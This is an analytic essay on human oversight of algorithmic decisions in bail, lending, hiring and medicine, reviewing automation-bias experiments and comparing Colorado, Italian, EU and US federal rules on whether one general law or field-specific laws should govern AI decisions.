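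A human overseer has to know when to distrust the software, but participants could not judge the score's accuracy in any version of the test, for loans or for defendants. They relied on the score more when its predictions were better in only one version, in which loan participants saw which facts had raised or lowered the prediction. When participants assessing defendants saw the same kind of explanation, they relied on the score less when its predictions were better. An explanation that helps a loan officer check a score may therefore not help a judge.

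Race also made a difference, though the researchers could test this only for defendants because the loan data did not record race. When the score was higher than participants' own estimates, they moved their estimates about halfway towards it for Black defendants, but only about an eighth of the way for white defendants. When participants gave their own estimate first, most of this gap disappeared.

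In the second experiment, reported in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, Green and Chen (2021) used 2,140 laypeople to test whether a score changes only people's estimates of risk or also the weight they give to risk. People deciding on bail must weigh risk against liberty, and people deciding on government loans must weigh it against the aim of helping people on low incomes. Some participants estimated risks and others made decisions about the same people, so that asking about risk would not influence the decisions.

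In the loan test, the score cut participants' average estimate of default risk from 38.5 to 24.3 per cent, which should have led to more loans. But they rejected almost the same share of applications, 22.1 per cent without the score and 23.1 per cent with it, because the score also made them more cautious. Among applicants they thought 30 per cent likely to default, they rejected 8.7 per cent without the score and 18.8 per cent with it.

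In the bail test, the score made people react more strongly to differences in risk. They became 6.3 percentage points less likely to detain a defendant whose risk they put at 30 per cent, and 8.7 points more likely to detain one whose risk they put at 60 per cent. In a simulation based on these results, this stronger reaction widened the gap between the detention rates of Black and white defendants from 5.6 to 7.5 points.

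Green and Chen do not know why the fields differed. They suggest that people already think about risk when they decide on bail, so a score strengthens that habit, whereas in lending it introduces a new worry. The participants did not notice the change in themselves. The software gave them a score without recommending a decision, and they were free to use it as they liked. Courts look for this kind of discretion when they ask whether a human really decided.

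### Recruiters and bankers

Laypeople on the internet are poor substitutes for trained staff. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran its experiment with professionals in the summer of 2023 and publicised the results in January 2025. The 1,411 participants worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*).

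Earlier, 528 members of the public had played the applicants. They added up numbers for five minutes and decided how much borrowed money to return. The human resources staff then chose whom to "hire" for the adding, and the bankers chose whom to "lend" to, from 12 pairs of applicants each. Their pay depended on how well a person they had chosen had done.

About a third of the professionals worked without software. Another third had advice from a "fair" model, which ignored gender and nationality. The rest had advice from a "generic" model, which used both and favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat. The researchers told the two groups with software which model they had, and warned users of the generic model that it might lead them to discriminate.

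The professionals followed the discriminatory advice as readily as the fair advice, but they did not follow either very often. When the software graded one applicant two grades above the other, they picked that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, although following the advice would have earned most of them more money. Even so, the biased model changed the results. The professionals favoured women slightly without software, showed no gender gap with the fair model, and favoured men with the biased model. The fair model did not remove the bias by nationality.

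So the reviewers ignored useful advice and still took on some of the software's bias. They overrode the software nearly half the time, which would look like vigorous oversight in a company's records but did not prevent discrimination.

The pay scheme is a reason for caution, because it rewarded picking the best performer and gave nobody a reason to be fair. But a bank's reviewer may be in a similar position. In follow-up interviews and workshops with 13 participants, people said they would put their employer's interests above their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the software. The published results mostly combine the two professions, so they show a weakness shared by recruiters and bankers but not which group reviews better.

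### Judges with and without a score

Researchers in Dane County, Wisconsin, randomly chose the cases in which a judge would see the Public Safety Assessment, a score that rates the risk that an arrested person will miss court or commit a new crime. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai and colleagues, 2020), an early analysis of 1,891 arrests, found that seeing the score made little overall difference to the judges' decisions. Seeing the score seemed to widen an existing gap between men and women and to have little effect on racial differences.

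*Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, a later analysis of the trial by Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, found that the score's recommendations did not significantly improve the accuracy of decisions on cash bail, and that following them without a judge would have given worse results than letting the judge decide. In the online experiments, the score alone had done better than the people. The difference may be due to the judges' experience or to what they learned at the hearing, but the studies also measured different things. The online participants were graded on their predictions, while the judges had to make decisions, which can be right for reasons unrelated to risk.

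A newer experiment in Utah uses the same score. *Triage Score* (2026) gives a method for comparing the judge alone, the judge with the score, and the score alone. The paper explains that "release" in its data means only that the judge required no cash bail. The defendant may still stay in jail, for instance because the arrest broke the terms of an earlier release. Researchers who counted every such decision as a release would misinterpret what happened next.

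Some of reviewers' mistakes also stay hidden under any trial design. In bail and lending, decision-makers see their mistakes only when they were lenient, according to the Minneapolis Fed, a regional bank of the US central banking system. A released defendant may fail to appear and a borrower may default, but nobody finds out whether a jailed defendant would have come to court or a refused applicant would have repaid. Reviewers therefore have a reason to lean towards the harsh choice, which the records then seem to support.

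When American courts introduced pretrial scores before 2020, supporters expected fewer people in jail. Green and Chen review several evaluations in which judges mostly overrode recommendations to release, and so detained far more people than expected. The judges were exercising independent judgement, as the law intends, but in favour of detention. Their decisions would still satisfy a rule that requires only that staff be able to override the software.

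### Doctors and radiologists

The largest trial on AI and human judgement comes from breast screening in Sweden. Gommers and colleagues published its main results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. The researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to two groups. In the standard group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the other, software rated the risk in each mammogram and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. The rating determined whether one or two radiologists read the mammogram.

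Screening with AI detected 80.5 per cent of cancers, compared with 73.8 per cent for standard screening, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between two screenings were 12 per cent less common in the AI group, though that difference could be due to chance. In interim results, the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44 per cent.

The result is good evidence for the arrangement as a whole, but it doesn't show how many of the software's errors the radiologists caught. The trial had no software-only group and did not include deliberately wrong ratings to test whether the radiologists noticed them. The result supports having one person look at every image and a second person read those with the highest risk.

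A trial that did plant errors was less reassuring. In 2025 Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All the doctors had taken a 20-hour course on AI and could consult advice from a large language model, a program that generates text. One group received correct advice, while the other received advice in which the researchers had planted errors on three of the six cases. The first group scored 84.9 per cent and the second 73.3 per cent. If the whole difference came from the three altered cases, the second group scored about 23 percentage points lower on those cases.

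The trial shows that doctors do worse with wrong AI advice than with right advice. It had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether a doctor with unreliable software does worse than a doctor with none. But these doctors still failed to catch errors despite having training and over twelve minutes per case. Training is one of the main things the AI Act requires for people who oversee high-risk systems.

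An older experiment measured automation bias differently. Forty clinicians read knee scans for a torn ligament, and Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, reports that automation bias accounted for 45.5 per cent of the errors they made with AI assistance. This figure does not measure the share of the software's errors that they missed. If clinicians made 22 errors with AI and ten came from accepting a wrong suggestion, the figure would be 45.5 per cent whether the software made 12 wrong suggestions and they caught two, or it made 200 and they caught 190.

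### What the studies can show about real stakes

The studies differ in ways that affect how far their results carry over.

| Study | Reviewers | Was the true outcome known? | Time | Wrong outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green and Chen, bail and loans | Laypeople | Yes | About 19 minutes for 30 to 40 cases in 2021 | Rough probabilities, neither right nor wrong in a single case |
| Joint Research Centre, hiring and lending | Professionals | Yes, applicants had already done the tasks | 12 quick choices | One model biased by design |
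| Dane County, bail | Judges | Only in part | Real hearings | Unknown |
| Swedish screening | Radiologists | Mostly, as missed cancers tend to appear later | Ordinary working conditions | Unknown |
| Doctors with a language model | Doctors | Yes, written cases | 75 minutes for six cases | Half, for one group |

No study in the table allows a clean comparison between doctors and loan officers, because the reviewers, tasks and software all change along with the field. Only the two studies by Green and Chen hold nearly everything else constant, and their participants were neither doctors nor loan officers.

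Green and Chen give two reasons for taking laypeople's results seriously anyway. Research has found that judges and finance professionals have many of the same biases as laypeople, some of them more strongly. In similar online experiments, laypeople have also used such scores much as real judges do. These reasons are fair, but the Dane County result suggests that they don't hold for everything.

In the online studies, Green and Chen could check participants' answers against known outcomes only because they used defendants whom judges had released and borrowers who had received loans. The studies therefore left out people whom judges had jailed or lenders had refused, for whom a reviewer's second look matters most.

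The biggest difference between experiments and practice may be how often the AI is wrong. When half of the advice is wrong, a careful doctor has several chances to become suspicious, but someone reviewing a tool that is wrong once in 200 cases might go weeks without seeing an error. Bauer writes that the human capacity to override, which the AI Act requires, "decays precisely when the system is good". A regulator cannot see the decay, because the outputs look the same whether or not the reviewer could have caught a mistake.

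Some differences between fields seem to come from the work itself. A diagnosis concerns something already true of the patient, so a doctor who doubts the software can order another test. Default and reoffending are future events. A loan officer can check an applicant's income, but no test will tell her whether he will repay. Medical reviewers can also learn from both false alarms and missed cases, since a needless biopsy comes back clear and a missed tumour grows.

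Feedback on outcomes doesn't always make people more accurate, though. In one version of the 2019 experiment, Green and Chen told participants what had happened to each defendant right after each estimate, and the participants' accuracy fell. Many began to answer 0 or 100 per cent after seeing that a defendant either did or did not miss court. Feedback on a whole month's cases might work better than feedback after each one.

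### Green's argument against oversight rules

Green's later paper, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), covers 41 policies and argues that people cannot do what these policies ask of them, which is roughly what his experiments suggest. It also argues that requiring a human check that does not work gives agencies a reason to adopt tools they could not otherwise defend. An agency can answer any criticism of the software by saying that a person makes the final decision, and when something goes wrong, that person takes the blame instead of the agency or the vendor.

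The report's cases include several such replies. The UK Home Office said that its visa tool only allocated applications, and South Wales Police pointed to the officer who compared the two faces. The Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges keep using a secret score as long as they received written warnings about it. Green and Chen cite that ruling because it relies on judges to discount bad scores, which their participants could not tell from good ones.

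According to *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025), Green wants "institutional oversight" to replace human oversight as the central mechanism. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and show evidence that its proposed human check works. The public could then review the plan and reject it before the agency adopted the tool.

His argument is strongest where the reviewer has only the information the software used, as many loan officers do, and weaker where she has other evidence. Officials who review airline passenger matches in Europe, for example, rejected most of them. Even a weak check can be better than none, provided nobody treats it as proof that the tool is sound. Australia's Robodebt scheme removed the officials who used to look at discrepancies, and it sent unlawful demands to hundreds of thousands of people.

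Green would say the agency should have to show that human review works. This seems right and is a modest demand, since a lender or hospital can test its reviewers on old cases before it buys the software. Such a requirement would also have changed the Austrian jobseekers' case, in which the court accepted guidelines, training and room for conversation as safeguards without figures on how advisers behaved.

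Kandikatla and Radeljić instead match the type of oversight to the risk. A person would approve each output in higher-risk uses, such as selecting patients for a clinical trial, and only monitor the system in low-risk ones. Most legislation takes a similar approach. But this bases the amount of human review on the stakes, not on how well reviewers in each field catch errors, so a bail judge and a radiologist would get the same instruction.

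### Withholding, slowing and counting overrides

Designers have tried to help human reviewers decide better, instead of just requiring review. One idea is to hide predictions the software is unsure about, so that the reviewer has to think for herself. Another is to show those predictions with a warning to make her pause. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches under British law, for consumer credit and for predicting reoffending.

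Both designs need a measure of uncertainty. Sargeant and colleagues use entropy, which for a predicted probability *p* is

*H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*).

Entropy, a measure of uncertainty, is 0 when the software gives a probability of 0 or 100 per cent and 1 when it gives 50 per cent. At 90 per cent it is about 0.47. If a lender sets the threshold for uncertainty at an entropy of 0.8, every prediction between roughly 24 and 76 per cent counts as uncertain.

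Suppose a lender hides uncertain predictions from its loan officers, who then decide those cases without help. If 10 per cent of applicants from a well-documented group fall in the uncertain range, and 30 per cent of recent immigrants do because they have short credit histories, immigrants are three times as likely to wait for an officer's unaided decision. Two people who are equally likely to repay can therefore get different procedures. Sargeant and colleagues think this could be unlawful discrimination under the Equality Act 2010, even though the same uncertainty threshold applies to everyone.

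They prefer the warning, a yellow flag beside the prediction, because the officer still has the information. The flag also appears more often for the same groups, so it too carries a legal risk, but they consider it easier to justify as proportionate. They do not claim the flag leads to better decisions. People find statements about uncertainty hard to interpret, and an officer might treat a yellow flag as a mark against the applicant.

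Hiding a prediction makes sense only if the person does better without it in the cases where it is hidden. There is little reason to expect that for bail and loans. A prediction of 50 per cent can be accurate because the case could go either way, and the officer has no more information about the future than the software has. Hiding predictions is more promising in medicine, because a doctor who gets no prediction can examine the patient or order a scan.

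There is better evidence for asking reviewers for their own view before they see the score. This approach gave the best results in both halves of the 2019 experiment, partly because people's own first estimates improved as they worked and saw the scores. It takes more time, which matters little for a loan but a lot for a triage nurse. It also gives a court the record it needs to tell whether a reviewer agreed with the score or merely deferred to it.

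Human review also depends on reviewers being motivated to check. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave groups of three specialists 20 minutes to check a system's grades for 82 exam answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every grade but found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to focus on borderline grades or the kinds of answer the system handled badly. The Swedish trial's second reader worked on a similar principle.

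The remaining reply to Green is to monitor what reviewers do. Gaudeul and colleagues recommend reviewing overrides for bias, and the EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) adds that staff should see data on their own performance. The override rate is the easiest thing to count, but it doesn't show whether reviewers are correcting errors or adding them. Suppose software gets 10 of 100 cases wrong and staff override five, a rate of 5 per cent. If the software was wrong in all five, five errors remain, but if it was right in all five, there are now 15.

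An organisation has to find out which of its reviewers' overrides of the software were right. A hospital can compare them with later diagnoses. A lender can follow up applicants whom an officer approved against the software's advice, but it can't see whether those she refused against that advice would have repaid. It could fill that gap by lending to a small random sample of people it would otherwise refuse, at a cost it can calculate in advance. A court could not ethically jail a random sample of defendants, though it could release some low-risk ones whom judges would have held. Organisations in any field could also measure directly how many errors a reviewer catches by adding cases with known errors to the ordinary queue, as airports do when they project fake weapons onto X-ray images of luggage.

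Monitoring also has to cover what the reviewer adds. At Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, recruiters can view the candidates the software recommends, then search for more themselves. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) separates the software's list, the recruiters' choices from it, and the candidates they add afterwards, to find the stage at which differences between men and women arise. Jobs were not randomly assigned to recruiters with or without the software, so the groups of jobs may differ in other ways. But an employer could keep the same three lists at almost no cost, and a police force could keep lists of the people its software flags, the flagged people its officers stop, and the people they stop without a flag.

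## Should there be one law for all AI decisions or a separate law for each field?

Legislators and scholars have variously favoured one general rule, a separate law for each field, or a general rule that demands more as the stakes rise. Reviewers have more time and better information in some fields than in others, which seems to favour separate laws. But a single law allows a ruling in one field to apply in another. The SCHUFA ruling on credit scores, for example, could apply to Austrian jobseekers because the same article of one law covers both.

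### The case for one general rule

Citron (2008) argued in *Technological Due Process* that software weakens the same protections wherever a government uses it. People get notices that do not explain the decision. Hearing officers tend to assume that the computer is right. Programmers alter rules when they turn them into code, and neither the public nor the courts can see the changes. One of her examples was Colorado's benefits system, where programmers encoded more than 900 incorrect rules between 2004 and 2007.

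Citron also thought the *Mathews* balancing test was unsuited to software, because finding out how a program works has a high fixed cost, while the benefit comes from many small corrections. Suppose a faulty program costs each of 5,000 claimants $600 a year, and finding the fault takes $300,000 of expert work. A judge who weighs one claimant's $600 against that cost will refuse the inspection, although it would be worth $3 million a year to the whole group.

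She wanted officials to check the quality of the software, because a hearing about one case is no longer enough to do so. Agencies would test programs and record the rules each program applied, and hearing officers would explain any reliance on a program's output. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center described the range of her proposal as "from public benefits to no-fly lists". Benefits claimants and airline passengers would not have to wait for a legislature to address the problem in their field.

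Article 22 of the GDPR applies a similar idea to companies as well as governments. It names no fields, so it automatically covers uses that nobody had thought of in 2016. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2020) notes in *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* that the Council of Europe's revised data protection convention goes further, giving people a right to learn the reasoning behind data processing whenever an organisation applies the results to them, however small the effect.

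### The case for separate laws

Zuiderveen Borgesius wants new rules on AI decisions to be specific to each field. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2018), his study for the Council of Europe, called the use of AI "too varied for one set of rules". His later paper compares AI with the industrial revolution, when countries responded with separate laws on safety at work, consumer protection and the environment.

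In Zuiderveen Borgesius's view, nobody can judge the fairness of an AI decision in the abstract, because each field rests on its own principles. Criminal law depends on the presumption of innocence, consumer transactions on freedom of contract, and insurance on pooling risks. If an insurer could predict every customer's costs exactly, it could charge sick people the full price of their illness, and its customers would no longer be sharing a risk. An accurate credit score does not undermine lending in the same way. He suggests asking, for each field, what the existing rules are for, what AI puts at risk, and whether the law needs to change.

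He concedes that legislators don't have to rewrite broad rules for each new technology, though such rules are hard to apply. He also wants better enforcement of the general laws on data protection and discrimination, and would add the new rules to them. His position is therefore closer to Citron's than his conclusion suggests.

Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price give another reason to consider each field separately in *Humans in the Loop* (2023). They list the jobs a person may do alongside a machine, such as correcting its errors, taking over when it fails, giving reasons, treating the affected person with dignity, taking the blame, or slowing the process down. A rule that merely requires a human leaves unclear which of these jobs the person must do. A triage nurse mainly has to catch mistakes quickly, because delay endangers patients. A sentencing judge also has to justify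 the punishment to the person receiving it, so an accurate decision without reasons is not enough, and taking more time may improve the decision.

The three authors regard it as a trap to assume that adding a person makes up for a machine's weaknesses. They want legislators to regulate the person and the machine together, as one system. This does not require a separate statute for every field, but whoever writes the rule must know how people in the field work.

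### One rule with adjustable demands

In *Morrissey v. Brewer* (1972), a parole case, the U.S. Supreme Court said that due process is "flexible" and requires whatever protections the situation demands. The Court quoted that sentence four years later in *Mathews*, a dispute about disability benefits. Article 14 of the AI Act takes the same approach by requiring oversight in proportion to the risk, as does Canada with its four impact levels.

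Supporters of a single law with a sliding scale, where requirements get stricter as the stakes rise, can point out that stakes vary as much within a field as between fields. Police software may suggest a street to patrol or a person to arrest, and a law on policing would treat both uses alike unless it had its own sliding scale. The difficulty with a sliding scale is that someone has to decide where each use belongs on it.

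### Is a human decision the right thing to promise?

Supporters of all three answers mostly assume that people should get a human decision, or at least a human check, when enough is at stake. The American law professor Aziz Huq doubts this in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020). He considers four possible grounds for such a right:

- people decide more accurately than machines;
- the person affected deserves a say and reasons;
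- machines do not treat people as individuals;
- automated decisions harm others besides the person concerned.

Huq concludes that none of them justifies a general right to a human decision. Software can be more accurate than an official, juries give no reasons, and people also judge others by category. He would replace that right with a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", meaning one that also respects due process, privacy and equality.

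The experiments on bail and loans only partly support Huq, because the score alone beat laypeople online but not judges in Wisconsin. His proposal would also work unevenly across fields. A hospital can usually find out which of its alerts were wrong, but a police force can't easily test its flags, so a man it flagged would have a right to a good machine and nobody could tell him whether he had got one. Until somebody can, it remains useful to have an officer or judge listen to his account.

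### Colorado's single definition

Colorado came close to adopting one rule for most private and public AI decisions. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) applied to every "consequential decision", meaning one with a material legal or similarly significant effect on whether, or on what terms, a person gets education, employment, financial services, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services.

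The act covered AI that was a "substantial factor" in such a decision, so an organisation could not escape it by having an employee sign off on the result. Developers and deployers had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and most deployers had to assess the impact of their systems every year. Anyone who received an adverse decision was to get the main reasons and a chance to appeal. The appeal had to allow human review if that was technically feasible, unless appealing was against the person's interests, for instance because a delay might endanger their life. With that exception, the same appeal rule could apply to both a bank and an emergency department.

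Even so, the act treated fields differently. It exempted systems cleared by the FDA, insurers subject to Colorado's own rules on algorithms, and banks whose regulators imposed equivalent requirements. It did not list policing among the decisions it covered. A crime victim whose case was closed by software might have argued that she had been denied an essential government service, which the act did cover, but an arrest does not deny anyone a service. The act also defined a deployer as someone "doing business" in Colorado, which hardly describes a police force.

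The act never took effect. According to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*, lawmakers moved its start from February to 30 June 2026, and the state's attorney general later confirmed that he would not enforce it. The AI company xAI had sued to stop it. The National Law Review reports that the US Justice Department asked to join the case on 24 April 2026, the department's first intervention against a state AI law. A federal court put enforcement on hold three days later.

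Colorado legislators introduced a replacement for the state's AI Act on 1 May, and the governor signed it on 14 May. The final votes were 34 to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). In *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act*, the lawyers Levi and Ghaemmaghami (2026) attribute the change to complaints from industry and the federal government, and say the law's focus shifted from preventing discrimination to transparency.

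### What replaced it

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies from 1 January 2027. It keeps a single definition of "consequential decision" but removes legal services from the fields covered. It also drops the duty of care on discrimination, though existing discrimination law still applies. The bill covers software whose output is more than a trivial factor in the decision and affects the outcome. After an adverse outcome, the deployer has 30 days to describe the decision and the software's role in it. The person affected can then correct factual errors in her data, but not the score itself, and can ask for "meaningful human review".

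The act defines that review more precisely than most laws do. The reviewer must be trained, have the authority to change the decision, and have enough information to understand the main factors behind the output. She must consider the available primary evidence and not default to the software's output. A loan officer who sees only a score could not meet this standard.

But a deployer has to offer such a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The 2024 act relaxed the duty when an appeal might endanger the person. The new act relaxes it for the wrong reason, that a review would cost the company too much, so a lender that refuses thousands of small loans may have the best excuse for not reviewing any of them.

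Health care stays on the list, but the act exempts Colorado hospitals covered by federal health privacy law from nearly all its duties, except when they act as employers. These hospitals must still give patients a general notice that they use such technology, and tell them more if it determines who gets financial help. Medical devices overseen by the FDA are also exempt. A lender, by contrast, may use its federal credit notice in place of the Colorado one only if it also meets Colorado's requirements.

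Both provisions avoid duplicating a field's own law, but only the credit provision requires that law to give the person the same protection. Federal health privacy law controls who may see a patient's records and lets her ask for corrections, but it does not entitle her to human review of a score. The hospital exemption therefore removes a protection without requiring that she have another.

Policing remains outside the act. In 2026 legislators shelved three bills to restrict police access to data that could identify people, including location records from number-plate readers, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Information Technology and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A 2022 Colorado law requires human review when public agencies base decisions with legal effects on facial recognition, but it does not cover other police scores.

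### Italy's separate provisions

Italy's Law 132 of September 2025 sets separate rules for several fields. In medicine, AI may support diagnosis and treatment, but a doctor must always make the decision, and patients have a right to know when AI is used. Employers must tell workers when they use AI. In the courts, only a judge may interpret the law, assess the facts and evidence, and decide the case.

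These differences suit the fields. A judge who adopted a program's ruling would be handing the job itself to the program, whereas an employer can reasonably leave some planning to software as long as workers know about it. The medical provision has a weakness, though. It sets no standard for how closely the doctor must check each output, so a doctor who approves each one in five seconds has formally made the decision.

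Italy's AI law has no provision on lending, and it left rules on police use of AI to a later government decree. The GDPR still protects a borrower who is refused a loan in Italy, as it does elsewhere in the EU. The Italian law also states that it creates no duties for AI systems beyond those in the AI Act. Italy can therefore leave gaps between its separate provisions, because general European rules apply where the Italian ones don't.

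### One standard for American federal agencies

In April 2025 the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21, which sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI in federal agencies. A use is high-impact if the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal or otherwise significant effect on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before using it, assess its likely impact, monitor it, train its operators, provide human oversight, and offer people a way to appeal where appropriate. The memorandum gave agencies a year to meet these requirements or stop the high-impact use.

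The same minimum applies to a federal hospital for veterans, a benefits office and federal police. But an agency's own chief AI officer can waive a required practice if following it would increase the overall risk or seriously obstruct the agency's work, and the agency must report the waiver to the budget office. The memorandum does not bind private banks, private hospitals or city police. It is also easier to replace than a statute, as the Trump administration showed by replacing the Biden administration's memorandum from the year before.

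The laws treat the lender, the hospital and the police force very differently:

| Law | Private lender's refusal | Private hospital's deterioration alert | City police flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado's 2024 act, never in force | Duties apply, unless equivalent bank rules do | Exempt if the FDA cleared it | No duties |
| Colorado's 2026 act | Duties apply, and a federal notice may be enough | Mostly exempt | No duties |
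| Italy's Law 132/2025 | No provision, but EU law applies | A doctor decides, and patients have a right to know | Left to a later decree |
| Memorandum M-25-21 | No duties | No duties | No duties |

### Who judges the stakes?

With separate laws, a legislature judges the stakes of each field in advance and in public. An open general rule leaves much of that judgement to courts, which usually make it after somebody has suffered harm and sued. Under a sliding scale, the organisation that wants to use the software often makes the first judgement, as happens under Canada's questionnaire and the American memorandum.

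Colorado's legislators chose which fields its AI act covers, and the attorney general writes rules on when an output materially influences a decision. Each company applies those rules to its own software. Only the attorney general can enforce the act's duties, and if he thinks a company can correct a violation, he must in most cases give it 60 days to do so before he acts. A person who thinks a lender has wrongly treated its software as outside the act can complain to him but cannot sue under the act.

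Legislatures have no product to defend, which is a good reason to let them set the minimum standard. But they hear more from companies and agencies than from people who do not know that software has scored them.

### How predictable is the law?

Two general laws can differ on whether they cover the same lender, although companies often want a single rule so that they know what to do. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, compares Colorado's act with California's new rules on automated decisions, which take effect on the same day. Suppose a trained loan officer reviews each score with the rest of the file and has the authority to overrule it. California's rules do not apply because the software has not replaced the human decision, but Colorado's act does if the score still affects the outcome. In the European Union, the answer depends on how heavily the lender relies on the score.

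Colorado's companies also had to prepare without final rules. The attorney general published a draft in August 2026 with detailed standards for material influence and meaningful review, according to the law blog Byte Back (2026). An interim draft followed in October, and the public hearing took place on 26 October, about two months before the act was due to apply. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, Crenshaw (2026) objected that several provisions went beyond the statute. The attorney general had offered to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw replied that this policy would not bind the attorney general later. The privacy group EPIC and two other consumer organisations asked for stronger rules.

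A law for a single field can be clearer than a general one. An American lender can compare its refusal letter with Regulation B, which names a reason that is not acceptable. But a narrow rule can be vague too. The FDA's rule on software for time-critical decisions does not define "time-critical". Examples and thresholds seem to matter more for clarity than the number of fields a rule covers. Colorado's act lets the attorney general publish examples for each field under the common definition. Its first version might have been easier to defend if companies had had such examples from the start.

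### Uses that no field-specific law covers

The choice between the three answers matters most for uses that a legislature has not considered. Under separate laws, people affected by such a use have no specific protection until the legislature acts, and Colorado's police bills show that it may not. Organisations have to comply with a general rule until the legislature grants an exemption. For example, trial-selection software may escape the AI Act's high-risk duties but not Article 22 of the GDPR.

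A general rule also has limits. Article 22 does not apply where a person has real influence on the decision. Colorado's 2026 act covers only what is on its list, and it excludes activities related to fraud prevention. That exclusion might exempt software like the Dutch and Australian systems that wrongly accused people on benefits, depending on how the attorney general and the courts read it.

A general rule can do harm in a field that lawmakers did not have in mind. Article 22, for instance, could forbid a hospital alert that saves lives. How much harm a general rule does depends on what it requires. A duty to test software and keep records would do little harm in any field. A duty to tell people that software has scored them would mainly need an exception for secret investigations. A duty to have a person decide could be dangerous on a hospital ward at night.

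That favours a modest general rule on testing, records and notice, with separate laws setting out when a person must make the decision and what that person must do. Legislators would still have to prevent the separate laws from reopening gaps in protection. Colorado's credit provision is a better model than its hospital exemption, because it lets a field's own rule replace the general one only where people get the same protection.
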